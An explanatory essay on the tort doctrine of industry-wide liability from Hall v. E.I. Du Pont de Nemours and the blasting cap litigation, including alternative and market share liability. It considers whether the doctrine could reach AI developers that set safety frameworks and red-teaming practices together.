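# Industry-wide liability after Hall v. Du Pont and the shared safety practices of AI companies

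## Unidentified wrongdoers and the meanings of enterprise liability

Under industry-wide liability, a theory in American tort law, a court can hold the makers of a product jointly liable for an injury when nobody can tell which of them made the item that caused it, provided they shared control over the feature that made the product dangerous. Judge Jack Weinstein of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York set out the theory in *Hall v. E.I. Du Pont de Nemours* (1972), a ruling on lawsuits by children injured by unlabelled blasting caps. Most later courts declined to follow him. The theory is relevant to AI because the companies that build the most capable systems now develop some of their safety practices together.

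The problem behind the theory is older than AI. Several companies sell the same kind of product with the same missing safeguard, and one item hurts someone. The victim may be able to show that every company was careless but not which one sold the item. FindLaw's *Market Share Liability In DES And Lead Pigment Cases* gives the example of a mother who moved with her one-year-old daughter into a house from the 1940s. The child developed lead poisoning, and the health department found high levels of lead in the painted surfaces. But the mother did not know the brand of paint or who had made the lead pigment in it, and her lawyer told her that a suit was unlikely to go forward without the right defendant.

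### What a plaintiff must ordinarily prove

A plaintiff suing for negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and damages, the elements the Supreme Court of Connecticut listed in *Connecticut Interlocal Risk Management Agency v. Jackson* (2019). The defendant must have owed the plaintiff a duty to take care and failed to meet it, and that failure must have caused an injury resulting in a loss for which a court can award money. People hurt by products can often sue under strict liability as well. They must then prove that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, but not that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to trace the injury to the defect and the defective product to the defendant.

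When the maker is unidentified, the claim fails on causation. The usual test, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2022) at Harvard Law School, is whether the plaintiff would more likely than not have escaped harm but for the defendant's actions. "More likely than not" is the ordinary civil standard of proof, called the preponderance of the evidence, and an even chance does not meet it. If six companies have equal sales and any of them could have made the item, the chance that a given company made it is about 17 percent. The plaintiff therefore loses against each company, even if she can prove with certainty that one of the six hurt her. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan (2008), repeating an earlier Michigan ruling, called identification of the product and its manufacturer the "threshold requirement" of a product liability action. A plaintiff who cannot meet it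 will usually lose before trial.

Without the rule, companies would pay for injuries they probably did not cause, and a plaintiff's lawyer could simply choose to sue the richest firm in the industry. But when all the suspects were careless and the evidence is gone, the rule lets all of them escape liability.

How much each defendant pays is a separate matter from whether it is liable. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect the whole loss from any one liable defendant, which must then seek shares from the others. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Suppose three equally responsible companies cause a loss of $900,000 and one of them is bankrupt. The plaintiff can recover the full $900,000 from either solvent company under joint and several liability, but only $300,000 from each under several liability, leaving her $300,000 short. Connecticut's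 legislature replaced joint and several liability with several liability in the tort reforms of the 1980s, so the amount a plaintiff recovers on the same finding of fault can depend on the state and the decade.

### Three established ways round the problem

Alternative liability began with a hunting accident. Two men hunting quail fired at the same bird, in the direction of a companion 75 yards away, and a pellet from one of their guns lodged in the companion's eye. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California required each man to prove that the shot was not his, and held each liable for the whole damage when neither could. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics that publishes influential summaries of the common law, wrote the rule into section 433B(3) of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. A plaintiff must show that all the defendants acted wrongfully,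 that everyone who could have caused the harm is before the court, and that the defendants' conduct was of the same kind and at roughly the same time. Nearly every state that has considered the rule accepts some version of it. In a product case, however, a plaintiff may be unable to bring every possible manufacturer to court if some are foreign or defunct, or if there are very many of them.

Concert of action covers people who do wrong together. Section 876 of the same Restatement makes a person liable for another's wrongful conduct if he acts with the other under a common design, or if he knows the conduct is a breach of duty and gives it substantial assistance or encouragement. He is also liable if he substantially assists a wrongful result while breaching a duty of his own. When two drivers race on a public road and one hits a bystander, both are liable. Their understanding can be tacit,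 but the plaintiff needs evidence that they planned the wrongful act together or that one helped the other commit it. Companies that merely copy one another may leave no such evidence because they had no such plan. The Supreme Court of California, in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), thought that if imitation counted as concert, virtually any manufacturer would be liable for the defective products of its entire industry.

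Market share liability, which the same court adopted in *Sindell*, lets a plaintiff recover without identifying the maker responsible. She sues the manufacturers of a substantial share of an interchangeable product. Each pays a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proves that it could not have made the item that harmed her. Over many cases, each company should pay for roughly the harm its own products did, but only if every maker's product is about equally dangerous. *Beyond Market Share Liability* (Rostron, 2004) found that courts have applied the doctrine to very few products because they insist on perfect "fungibility", or interchangeability. The doctrine therefore does not help a plaintiff who cannot identify the responsible maker when makers' products differ in design and risk.

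The states that adopted market share liability disagreed on how far to take it. According to FindLaw, Washington presumes that the defendants have equal shares until one proves a smaller share. New York measures shares across the whole national market, and a company that made the drug for the relevant use cannot avoid liability by showing that it did not cause the particular plaintiff's injury. New York therefore bases liability almost entirely on the overall risk a company created.

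Alternative liability formally keeps that link but shifts the burden of proof, so that each defendant must prove he did not cause the harm. The Connecticut case shows how this works when nobody has evidence of who caused the harm. One night in 2012, three teenagers explored an abandoned mill, smoked about five cigarettes each and threw the lit butts on the wooden floor, and the mill burned down. Fire investigators blamed the cigarettes, but nobody could say whose, so the trial judge ended the case. The Supreme Court of Connecticut revived it. If the plaintiff proved that all three were careless and none could clear himself, all three would be liable, in equal shares because the state had given up joint and several liability. The judges also declined to limit the rule to defendants who know more than the plaintiff about the cause. They thought such a limit might encourage wilful ignorance,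 and cited a New York decision in which the court had the same concern about distributors who fail to label or track their products.

Justice Frank Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell*, objected that where defendants can no more disprove causation than plaintiffs can prove it, shifting the burden guarantees that plaintiffs win on that issue. This seems right as a description, and the Connecticut judges more or less accepted it, since they saw the presumption against the defendants as the whole purpose of the rule. The moral defence of the rule is that somebody has to bear the uncertainty, and people who have all been careless have a weaker claim to be spared than the person they endangered. That argument weakens as the number of suspects grows. If every suspect is equally likely to have done the harm, the chance that a given defendant did it is one in two for the hunters, one in three for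 the smokers, and half a percent for the roughly 200 companies that had made the drug in *Sindell*.

### Three ideas with one name

Lawyers often call the theory behind the 1972 ruling "enterprise liability". The phrase also has an older, broader meaning, and a closely related idea appears in writing on medical AI. The three ideas concern different questions, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the others.

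In the broad sense, enterprise liability is the policy of making those who carry on an activity pay for the accidents it typically causes, whether or not anyone was careless. Under workers' compensation, for example, an employer pays for injuries that arise out of the work, regardless of fault. Kyle Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026) proposes such a scheme for physical injuries from self-driving cars, medical AI and robots. Manufacturers and the businesses that deploy the systems would pay under a federal statute, with scheduled benefits and an administrative tribunal, and victims would lose their state tort claims for the harms covered.

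Logue's case rests on three conditions. First, the AI business must be the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply and will respond to a financial incentive to do so. Second, consumers must be hard to influence, which he thinks they are, partly because health and disability insurers do not charge people more for using risky AI products. Third, the risk that remains after sensible precautions must be insurable, with accidents happening to people more or less independently. Financial advice does not meet the third condition, because a market crash hits every client at once. For financial and legal AI, Logue would keep existing tort and fiduciary law, including strict liability for errors of execution. By the same logic, a single AI failure that injured many people at once would seem to be a problem for his scheme even if the injuries were physical.

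Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, questions whether the broad policy suits AI. He attributes much of its appeal to the opacity of AI decisions. Many tort scholars have concluded that victims will ordinarily be unable to prove negligence or a defect, and mainstream theory treats that difficulty as grounds for strict liability. Geistfeld considers the theory biased towards this result. The dispute is mostly about whether a victim should have to prove fault. Under a no-fault rule, she would still need to identify the company whose system injured her, unless a statute paid claims out of a common fund.

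"Common enterprise" liability joins the different parties behind one system. Benny Chan, in *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022), suggests that courts treat the physician, the hospital and the manufacturer of a clinical AI system as a single enterprise and hold them strictly liable. He is concerned about patients who know where they were treated but cannot tell whether the doctor, the hospital or the software was to blame. Existing law places different duties on each of them, and an opaque system makes responsibility even harder to divide. Chan expects his approach to help patients recover and to give all three parties a strong reason to take care. Linking parties in this way has some precedent. In a 1964 case that Weinstein relied on, the Supreme Court of California held a car dealer strictly liable for defective cars because it was an integral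 part of the enterprise that produced and sold them.

Industry-wide liability applies to competitors in a market rather than to companies along a supply chain. Each defendant sells its own version of the product, and nobody knows whose version caused the harm. The defendants are grouped together because they jointly controlled the risk, meaning that they shared power, by agreement or common practice, over a safety feature of their products. If a diagnostic program harmed a patient, Logue's scheme would make the program's manufacturer and the business that deployed it pay without any finding of fault, and under Chan's the doctor would be liable too. An industry-wide claim would be brought against rival software companies. It would make sense only if nobody could tell whose program the hospital had used and the rivals had jointly controlled the safety practice at issue.

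Some of the confusion began with the 1972 opinion. Judge Weinstein of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York used "enterprise liability" for the broad policy of placing the foreseeable costs of an activity on those best able to reduce them, and he discussed joint control of risk under a separate heading. Later lawyers used the phrase for his whole theory. In *Sindell*, the Supreme Court of California preferred "industry-wide" as more accurate, and it is certainly less ambiguous.

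### Terms from AI

In AI, a frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully. If developers set their frameworks and red-teaming practices together, a plaintiff could argue that they jointly controlled the risk. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run the model outside the developer's view. The developer then has no record of what a user did with it, and a victim may have as much trouble identifying the model's maker as the children in Hall had identifying the maker of a blasting cap destroyed in its own explosion.

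## The blasting cap lawsuits, 1969 to 1975

### The caps and their makers

A blasting cap is a small metal tube of sensitive explosive that sets off a larger charge such as dynamite. Miners and construction crews fire it with a burning fuse or an electric current, but it is easy to set off by accident. According to the US government circular *Accidents to Children from Blasting Caps* (Harrington, 1944), curious children would poke a nail, a piece of wire or a lighted match into the cap's open end, or hit the cap with a rock or a hammer. Scores of these accidents happened every year, many of them to children under 12. Some of the children went blind and some died.

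Harrington mostly blamed the adults who left the caps lying around, dropped them near blasting sites, or stored them and forgot them. The manufacturers had known of the danger for years and had tried to publicise it. This account supports the companies' argument in the later lawsuits that other people's carelessness caused the accidents, but it also helps the plaintiffs by showing that the industry knew well before the 1950s that blasting caps injured children.

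The markings on the casing were usually the only reliable evidence of who had made a cap, as Weinstein noted in 1972, and the explosion often destroyed them. A child who had picked up a stray cap near a mine would also have had no receipt or supplier to help identify the manufacturer.

Few companies could have made the caps. In 1912 a court ordered the break-up of Du Pont's explosives monopoly, which created two competitors, Hercules and Atlas. Du Pont, Hercules, Atlas, American Cyanamid and Olin Mathieson made up most of the American blasting cap industry for the next half-century. In 1913 the explosives industry formed a trade association, the Institute of Makers of Explosives (IME), to look after its general welfare and promote the safe transport, storage, use and handling of explosives.

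Weinstein described the IME, a small organisation, in *Chance v. E.I. Du Pont de Nemours & Company* (1974). A Secretary-Treasurer ran its New York office with four full-time employees and one part-timer, and a safety consultant worked from Wilmington, Delaware. Members paid dues in proportion to their sales. Any power to make industry-wide decisions lay with the standing committees, which consisted of representatives of the manufacturers, so employees of competing companies made those decisions. One committee developed a safety education programme, which began with news releases, radio spots and selective mailings and grew to include mass mailings to schools, television spots and magazine advertisements.

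The manufacturers also tracked accidents through the IME. According to figures the plaintiffs attributed to IME data, the companies knew of 86 to 137 blasting cap accidents involving children each year from 1955 to 1959, or at least 480 in total. The companies did not deny knowing about the accidents but said they had taken every reasonable step to prevent them. The plaintiffs said the industry put no warning on individual caps until 1965.

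### The first complaint and its antitrust claim

On 14 March 1969, injured children and their parents sued the IME and almost every American manufacturer of blasting caps in the federal court for the Eastern District of New York. The 43 plaintiffs made 230 claims against 15 defendants and asked for more than $200 million.

Forty-four of the claims relied on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal statute against agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs alleged the manufacturers had conspired to eliminate competition in safety by holding back safer caps and leaving off proper labels. In a competitive market, a company might sell a safer cap to win customers, and its rivals might then have to follow. An agreement not to compete on safety would remove that pressure. The antitrust claims also had a procedural use, because a federal court can hear them regardless of which states the parties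 come from.

The antitrust claims failed because they were filed too late, Weinstein ruled in *Hall v. E.I. Du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1970). Private antitrust suits had a four-year limit, and the most recent accident in the complaint had happened in 1961, so the time had run out by 1965. The plaintiffs argued that the limit should not run against a child. Weinstein called the question novel, since people who bring antitrust suits are ordinarily adult businessmen or corporations, but he ruled against the plaintiffs. Courts had refused to make an exception for children under other federal time limits, apparently on the assumption that a relative or friend would sue on the child's behalf. Congress had also wanted antitrust disputes to end reasonably quickly.

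The alleged secrecy of the conspiracy did not give the plaintiffs more time either. Weinstein reasoned that conspiracies are normally secret, so if secrecy alone suspended the time limit, the limit would have little effect. The families had known about the injuries since the explosions and could have sued in state court. He did not decide whether an agreement to leave warnings off a product could violate the Sherman Act.

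Without the antitrust claims, only state-law claims remained, and a federal court could hear them on the basis of the parties' citizenship only if no plaintiff came from the same state as any defendant. The Hall family lived in New York, where the IME had its office, and two Virginia families had sued Olin Mathieson, a Virginia corporation. Weinstein said he would dismiss the whole complaint unless the plaintiffs who could still sue in his court filed an amended one within 30 days.

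The plaintiffs who continued split into two lawsuits. Three families, the Halls of New York, the Balls of Ohio and the Brieses of North Dakota, filed an amended complaint in the original case. They dropped the IME as a defendant because it was a New York association, and the court would have lost jurisdiction with it and the Halls on opposite sides. Thirteen children from ten other states were the plaintiffs in a new lawsuit, *Chance*. None of them came from New York, so they could sue the IME as well as the manufacturers.

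### Two cases in one opinion

Weinstein ruled on both lawsuits in a single opinion on 18 May 1972. He began by saying that they arose from eighteen accidents, but the details he gave add up to fifteen accidents involving eighteen children.

The thirteen children in *Chance* were injured in twelve unrelated accidents between 1955 and 1959, in Alabama, California, Maryland, Montana, Nevada, North Carolina, Tennessee, Texas, Washington and West Virginia. They sued the IME and six companies: Du Pont, Hercules, Atlas, American Cyanamid, Olin Mathieson and Austin Powder. (Weinstein counted Austin as a manufacturer in 1972, but by 1974 he had established that it sold blasting caps and did not make them.) None of the children could say which company had made the cap that injured them.

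The plaintiffs argued that the companies had acted together. They alleged that the companies had collected accident figures through the IME and knew that their caps often injured children. According to the plaintiffs, the companies had discussed putting a warning on each cap, decided against it, and then lobbied against legislation that would have required one. The plaintiffs also said that the companies should have made caps that were harder for a child to set off.

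The companies disputed nearly all of this. They pointed to the printed notices and placards they had used to warn users and the public. They doubted that anyone could have labelled individual caps in the 1950s, and said that labelling would have been expensive and might not have prevented the accidents. They argued that the children, who were neither customers nor intended users, had got the caps only through someone else's carelessness. They also said that some of the caps might have come from Canada or from American firms that had since gone out of business.

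In 1972 Weinstein was ruling only on the companies' request to dismiss the case before trial, so he did not have to settle any of these disputes. He could dismiss the case only if it was beyond doubt that the plaintiffs could prove no set of facts that would entitle them to win. He concluded that they might be able to show that the companies had jointly controlled the risk, and he let the negligence and strict liability claims continue. He dismissed the separate assault and conspiracy claims, but the plaintiffs could still use their conspiracy allegations as evidence that the companies had acted together.

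Weinstein also postponed dealing with the differences between states' tort laws, although the accidents had happened in ten states. For the time being, he assumed a single national body of state tort law, which he called a "gross first approach". This was reasonable for a preliminary motion, since states agreed on much of product liability law. But it meant that he had approved the theory without deciding whether any particular state accepted it.

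The families in *Hall*, by contrast, said they knew who had made the caps. They alleged in their amended complaint that Hercules had made the caps that injured Philip and Douglas Hall in Suffolk County, New York, in April 1956 and Dennis and Daryl Briese in Bismarck, North Dakota, that July. They alleged that Du Pont had made the cap that injured Christopher Ball in Ohio in April 1961. Each family still sought damages from both companies, on the theory that the whole industry was responsible for the missing warnings.

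Weinstein dismissed each family's claim against the company that had not made its cap. Du Pont and Hercules were the only defendants left because they were the only two companies the three families could identify, and he thought this an arbitrary way to choose who should answer for an industry. The families also did not need joint liability, because each could sue the company that had made its cap and get an adequate remedy under ordinary law. He sent the Briese and Ball cases to federal courts in North Dakota and Ohio and kept the Hall boys' claim against Hercules. Their father's own claim for medical expenses was too late.

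The doctrine that lawyers call *Hall* therefore comes from *Chance*. The opinion is called *Hall* because that case comes first in its title, but the joint claims in *Hall* itself failed, even though the families had made most of the same allegations about cooperation in the industry. Weinstein was willing to consider joint liability where the plaintiffs had sued substantially the whole industry and could not find out which company had hurt them. So he was not proposing that companies that cooperate on safety should generally pay for injuries caused by one another's products.

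### Evidence of a joint decision

The next problem in *Chance* was where to hold the trial and which state's law to apply. In 1972, Weinstein had thought that his own court could decide whether the companies had acted jointly, and that courts in the ten states could then deal with the circumstances of each accident. He considered it unfair to make the plaintiffs prove the same joint activity in ten separate cases.

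This plan was much easier to carry out if one state's law governed joint liability in all the cases. New York's courts applied the law of whichever state had the greatest concern with each issue, so the plaintiffs tried to show that the industry had decided in New York not to label its caps. In another 1972 ruling, *Chance v. E.I. Du Pont de Nemours & Co.*, Weinstein concluded that he could find the facts relevant to this question without a jury. He then held a hearing, took testimony and examined the industry's documents.

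Weinstein announced his findings on 23 January 1974. He agreed with the plaintiffs on the main factual question, finding that the industry had jointly decided not to label individual caps. His opinion describes two episodes in some detail.

The earlier one took place in 1927. An IME subcommittee working in Wilmington on warnings for boxes of blasting caps recommended cautionary labels on boxes and cartons, and printed inserts with advice on safe use. The IME's Standardization Committee considered the report in Cincinnati on 12 May. According to its minutes, the committee decided that it was "impractical to mark each individual cap or detonator or other device" and recommended that nobody attempt it. The report was approved at Atlantic City the following month.

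The later episode began in May 1954, when Representative Clifford Young of Nevada introduced a bill to ban blasting caps from interstate commerce unless they were stamped or labelled as dangerous. Hercules was the first company to respond, and it acted on its own. Its representatives visited Young in Washington, told him about the industry's safety programme, and argued that labels on individual caps would be counterproductive because they might attract children. Young asked how much labelling would cost.

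The companies worked out their answer together. IME members based in Wilmington met in November to discuss the figures. In December a Hercules executive asked the IME's Secretary-Treasurer to collect and combine the companies' estimates, so that none of them would have to reveal its costs to a competitor. In January 1955 the IME's Executive Committee met at the Waldorf Astoria in New York, and the industry agreed on a common position on the bill. A delegation gave Young the combined figure in March, and he apparently decided not to press the bill further.

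It seems plausible that the companies jointly decided not to label their caps, although Weinstein stated this conclusion in a single sentence and did not explain exactly what it rested on. The same companies had sat on the same committees for decades, and one of those committees had recommended in writing against labelling. But the 1927 recommendation came nearly thirty years before the accidents, and Weinstein did not decide that it represented the policy of the whole industry. The events of 1954 and 1955 show that the companies agreed on how to respond to a bill that would have made labelling compulsory, which is not quite the same as agreeing that none of them would label voluntarily. Each company might have had its own reasons not to.

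Weinstein did not accept that the labelling decision had been made in New York. The committee had done its work in 1927 in Wilmington, Cincinnati and Atlantic City. The January 1955 meeting was the only time in the IME's fifty years that the evidence linked industry-wide labelling policy to New York. The evidence was also consistent with the companies having made policy without the IME, by telephone, by post and at meetings in their own offices. This is somewhat at odds with the 1972 opinion, in which Weinstein had paid a lot of attention to the trade association. By 1974 it seemed that the association might have been only one of several ways the companies coordinated.

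The plaintiffs proved that the companies had cooperated, but not that they had made a significant part of their labelling policy in New York. Weinstein said that he would have been inclined to apply New York law to joint liability if they had. Instead, he held that New York's courts would apply the law of the state where each accident had occurred. He could not choose another single state's law based on where the policy was made, because the companies had coordinated across the country. He thought that only Congress, or uniform legislation by the states, could regulate such an industry consistently. A federal standard might have been the most suitable, but Congress had not enacted one for the years in question, and he did not think it appropriate for a judge to create one.

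### The end of the joint case

Once the law of ten states applied, a single trial was no longer practical. Jurors would have had to keep a separate set of legal rules in mind for each accident. Weinstein would have had to work out how each state would treat joint liability, with few precedents to go on, and judges in those states were better placed to do that. The witnesses, doctors and hospital records were also local. Local jurors would know more about local conditions, and Weinstein gave the example of Eugene Mullens and Jerry Collins, two West Virginia boys who, according to a 1957 newspaper report, were playing with a cap that a worker had brought out of the mines. A West Virginia jury could best judge whether blasting caps were familiar objects around coal mines.

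Weinstein therefore separated the cases and transferred each to the federal court for the district where the accident had happened. The plaintiffs kept the documents and testimony they had gathered jointly, but each now had to prove the industry's joint activity separately, a burden he had called unfair in 1972.

Weinstein's 1974 findings did not replace that proof, because he made them to decide whether to separate and transfer the cases and wrote that they were binding for that purpose only. A Nevada jury could have heard the same evidence and decided that there had been no joint decision. Even if the jury had agreed with Weinstein about the facts, the judge could still have ruled that Nevada did not recognise this kind of joint liability. It is therefore an overstatement to cite the blasting cap litigation as a case in which an industry was held liable for its shared safety practices.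 In 1972 Weinstein held only that the plaintiffs might be able to establish liability, and his 1974 findings covered only some of the facts they needed to prove.

The Montana case, *Lehtonen v. E.I. DuPont de Nemours & Co.* (1975), ended a year later without any discussion of joint liability. A cap had exploded in Butte on 6 May 1956 and injured a child named Lehtonen. On 11 February 1975, Chief Judge Russell Smith of the federal court in Montana gave judgment for all the defendants because the lawsuit had been filed too late.

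Montana normally allowed three years to sue for an injury of this kind, but it gave people injured in childhood until a year after they turned 21. Lehtonen turned 21 on 31 July 1968 and so had until the end of July 1969. The original *Hall* complaint, filed in March 1969 with Lehtonen among the plaintiffs, met the deadline. But Weinstein dismissed that complaint in April 1970 and allowed 30 days to file an amended one. Lehtonen did not file one, and the original action ended on 11 May. *Chance* was a new lawsuit. Smith gave its filing date as 2 January 1970 and Weinstein as September 1970, both after the deadline.

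Lehtonen's last option was a Montana law that gave some plaintiffs an extra year to sue again after their first case ended. The law excluded people who had voluntarily dropped their case or neglected to pursue it. In 1972 the Supreme Court of Montana refused the extra year to a plaintiff who had lost a case by failing to have a summons issued in time. Smith read that decision as excluding anyone who could have taken a step to prevent dismissal but did not. On that reading, Lehtonen lost the right to sue by not filing an amended complaint in the spring of 1970.

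The outcomes of the cases in the other nine states are unclear. Some of those plaintiffs may have had similar trouble with time limits, since all the accidents in *Chance* had happened by 1959. The dismissal in Montana is not evidence against the theory of joint liability, because Smith never had to consider it.

### Warnings on blasting caps today

By the time the first complaint reached court, the industry had begun to put warnings on individual caps, and federal regulation then moved toward warnings too. On 28 March 1969, two weeks after the families sued, the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its regulations, carried a notice about blasting caps with the warning "Keep out of the reach of children".

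Because a blasting cap has so little room for text, later federal rules allow a manufacturer to leave that sentence off an individual cap if the cap carries a short warning in the largest type practicable and the outer carton has a complete one. For many years the short warning had to be "DANGEROUS—BLASTING CAPS—EXPLOSIVE". In October 2006 the IME asked for "detonator" to be allowed as an alternative, since it had become the more common term in the industry. It argued that requiring both words on such a small object had no practical benefit. The Consumer Product Safety Commission agreed, and its *Labeling Amendment of Blasting Caps* (2009) took effect on 9 June 2009.

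Manufacturers must therefore now do what the IME's committee called impractical in 1927. This does not prove that they could have done it at a reasonable cost in the 1950s. The companies disputed that in *Chance*, and Weinstein left the question for a trial. The short warning also does not mention children. A child who finds a loose cap without its carton must be able to read the warning and understand from the words "dangerous" and "explosive" to leave the cap alone.

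## How the 1972 ruling makes an industry jointly liable

Judge Weinstein never listed the elements of his theory in one place in his 1972 ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York. He discussed duty, joint control of risk, enterprise liability in the broad sense, and the burden of proof under separate headings, and it is not always clear how they fit together. A plaintiff relying on his reasoning would first have to prove ordinary wrongdoing by each company.

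### Breach of duty by each company

A manufacturer is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care. How much care is reasonable depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, and on the cost of preventing it. Weinstein noted that a small chance of death can justify more expensive precautions than a larger chance of a minor injury, and that people who deal in explosives have a legal duty to take particular care.

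The companies replied that they owed the children no duty, because a manufacturer is ordinarily liable only for injuries from the intended use of its product. Two earlier rulings on explosives supported them. In one, Du Pont had made blasting caps under contract for the Army, and the judges held that it could not have foreseen an untrained person using them. Weinstein saw the intended-use rule as one application of a broader rule, that a manufacturer must guard against the kinds of harm it can foresee, including harm from misuse. He cited a case about a child who died after eating furniture polish. Polish is not meant to be eaten, but its manufacturer knows that people keep it in homes with children. The blasting cap companies were in a weaker position than the polish maker, because they allegedly had annual figures on blasting cap accidents.

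Even a foreseeable accident does not prove a breach, because the precaution may have cost too much. Courts often treat the cost of a label as trivial, but Weinstein accepted that it might not have been for blasting caps in the 1950s and left the matter for trial. The plaintiffs would also have to show that a warning might have prevented the particular accident. A worker's carelessness in leaving a cap where a child could find it would not excuse a manufacturer that should have anticipated it.

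Strict liability would make this stage somewhat easier for the plaintiffs, and seven of the ten states where the children were injured had adopted it or an equivalent. But whether the missing warning made the cap unreasonably dangerous would again depend on how foreseeable and serious the harm was, and on cost.

A company could not defend itself just by showing that its rivals left off warnings too. Weinstein cited *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), in which a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though most owners did not supply them. Without that principle, an industry could set its own legal standard by agreeing to take few precautions.

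### Three ways to show joint control

Proof that every company was careless would not connect any of them to a particular injury. Weinstein used joint control of risk to help make that connection. He traced the idea to old English assault cases such as *Sir John Heydon's Case* (1613), in which the judges treated one group member's act as the act of all. He found three elements in these cases: the group caused harm, its members cooperated, and their conduct violated a legal standard of care.

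The companies argued that businesses become jointly responsible only if they conspire to do intentional harm or form a partnership or joint venture. They said a joint venture means sharing profits and pursuing a few objectives over a short period, and that a permanent trade association does neither.

Weinstein answered by citing a 1968 California case in which a savings bank had financed a housing development. The bank and the developer did not share profits, so they were not joint venturers. But the bank had extensive control over the project, and the judges held it liable because it should have realised that a developer with so little capital would be tempted to build shoddy houses. Weinstein concluded that companies can jointly control a risk without sharing profits. The case supports that conclusion, but it is weaker support for making one company pay for another's product, because the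 bank was liable for its own negligence and the judges expressly declined to hold it liable for the developer's.

According to Weinstein, a plaintiff can show joint control in any of three ways:

1. The companies explicitly agreed on warnings or other safety features and acted on the agreement.
2. The companies behaved in parallel, in a way that supports an inference of tacit agreement or cooperation.
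3. The companies acted independently but all followed an industry-wide standard or custom on the safety feature.

Explicit agreement is the classic form of concert of action, and it is what the children in *Chance* alleged.

Weinstein treated tacit agreement the same way because it has the same effects, but he did not explain how much parallel conduct a plaintiff would need to show. Naomi Sheiner (1978), in *DES and a Proposed Theory of Enterprise Liability*, looked to antitrust law for an answer. She was writing about DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages and researchers later linked to cancer in the daughters of women who took it. In antitrust cases, a jury may infer a conspiracy from consciously parallel behaviour, but lower courts have generally wanted further evidence that the companies depended on one another. Sheiner thought courts in injury cases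 should allow the inference if the companies knew they were acting alike and benefited from it, the industry was generally cooperative, and there was at least a little evidence of explicit agreement.

Independent adherence to a standard is by far the most radical of Weinstein's three routes, because the companies need not have had any contact with one another. Each could have decided alone to sell blasting caps without warnings. Weinstein justified this route by arguing that competition often leads a whole industry to adopt the same safety practices, and that the industry then acts as a collective unit, stabilising what its members spend on safety features and creating a custom that influences the standard of care but does not settle it.

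If nobody pays to label blasting caps, no company is at a cost disadvantage to a rival that leaves the labels off, and a company sued over a missing label can point out that everyone else's caps lack one too. Competitors affect one another in these ways in almost every industry, so if that were enough for full joint liability, most manufacturers would be liable for their rivals' defects.

Weinstein therefore limited this route. He wrote that industry-wide practices alone would not support joint liability "in all circumstances", citing *Hall*, where the three families knew who had made the caps. Where the maker was unknown, as in *Chance*, the same evidence could support finding joint control and shifting the burden of proof to the defendants. The restriction seems sensible, since a plaintiff who knows the maker can sue it.

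Weinstein's remarks on tacit agreement and independent adherence were also unnecessary to the ruling. He said he had discussed them only to show how much stronger the plaintiffs' position was, because they had alleged explicit cooperation. A later plaintiff with evidence only of a common custom could quote those remarks but would have no holding from him on such facts.

### What to ask about a trade association

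In *Chance*, much of the alleged cooperation had gone through the IME. Weinstein considered it critical to know whether the companies had collected and shared their knowledge of the accidents as a group, and whether they had made joint decisions based on it. He listed the facts that the parties would have to explore:

- the size of the association and who belonged to it
- its announced and actual aims on safety
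- how it made decisions on the safety measure in dispute
- how it gathered information about accidents
- its safety programme, and how the association and its members carried it out
- anything else the association and its members did about safety at the time, such as lobbying legislators

The answers would help determine whether there was joint control and what the remedy, if any, should be. The plaintiffs did not have to show, as the companies had argued they must, that the industry was "rigidly controlled" through the IME, or that the companies had cooperated for an especially reprehensible purpose. Weinstein thought the earlier cases showed that people can share control of a risk through many kinds of relationship, even if they do nothing illegal apart from failing to take care.

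He did not say how much weight each of these facts should carry. How decisions were made is probably the most informative, because an association can collect accident figures and still leave each member free to label its own products. The members would then have shared knowledge of the risk, but it would be harder to say that they shared control of it. The safety programme is harder to weigh, because a company would rely on it to show that it had taken care, while a plaintiff could use it to show that the companies had handled safety together.

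### Why liability might fall on the whole industry

Weinstein next argued from enterprise liability in the broad sense, which puts the cost of a risk on whoever is best able to reduce it. An employer, for example, pays for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer took every reasonable precaution.

The party in the best position to take precautions is usually a single business. Weinstein thought pollution from many sources was different, because the only feasible way to estimate the damage and devise a remedy is to consider the polluters as a group. He saw the blasting cap industry similarly. An individual manufacturer was unlikely to collect national figures on accidents to children, and it was reasonable for the manufacturers to give this job to an association they all paid for. He therefore suggested that the industry and its association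 were "the logical locus at which precautions should be taken and liability imposed".

This argument is more convincing about information than about labels. A company might well need national figures to understand how often its product injured children. But once it had them, it could have put a warning on its own caps without anyone else's help, assuming that labelling was feasible. If so, it also made sense to hold the individual manufacturer liable for the missing warning, and the best reason for suing the whole industry was that nobody knew which manufacturer had made the caps that injured the children.

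To succeed on this ground, plaintiffs would have to prove that the defendants were jointly aware of the risk and jointly able to reduce or affect it. Weinstein emphasised that these requirements were especially suited to industries with few producers. He wrote that what was fair for "five or ten producers" might be "manifestly unreasonable" for a decentralised industry with thousands of small ones.

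Weinstein did not explain the limit any further, but the reasons are fairly obvious. Five companies can meet, agree on a warning and notice if one of them leaves it off. A small producer among thousands has little influence over the others and may never have heard of most of them. Weinstein also left it unclear how the rule applies to industries with more than ten producers but fewer than thousands. If there were fifty or two hundred manufacturers, they could argue that their industry was too big, and a plaintiff could reply that a few of them dominated it.

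Applying the argument to competitors raises another difficulty. Weinstein relied on the 1964 California ruling that made a car dealer strictly liable alongside the manufacturer, drawing four considerations from it: the standard of care, the defendants' ability to promote safety, the consumer's need for protection, and the defendants' ability to divide the cost between themselves in a continuing business relationship. A dealer and a manufacturer can divide the cost in their next contract, but competing manufacturers may have no contract to adjust. Members of a trade association do at least deal with one another regularly.

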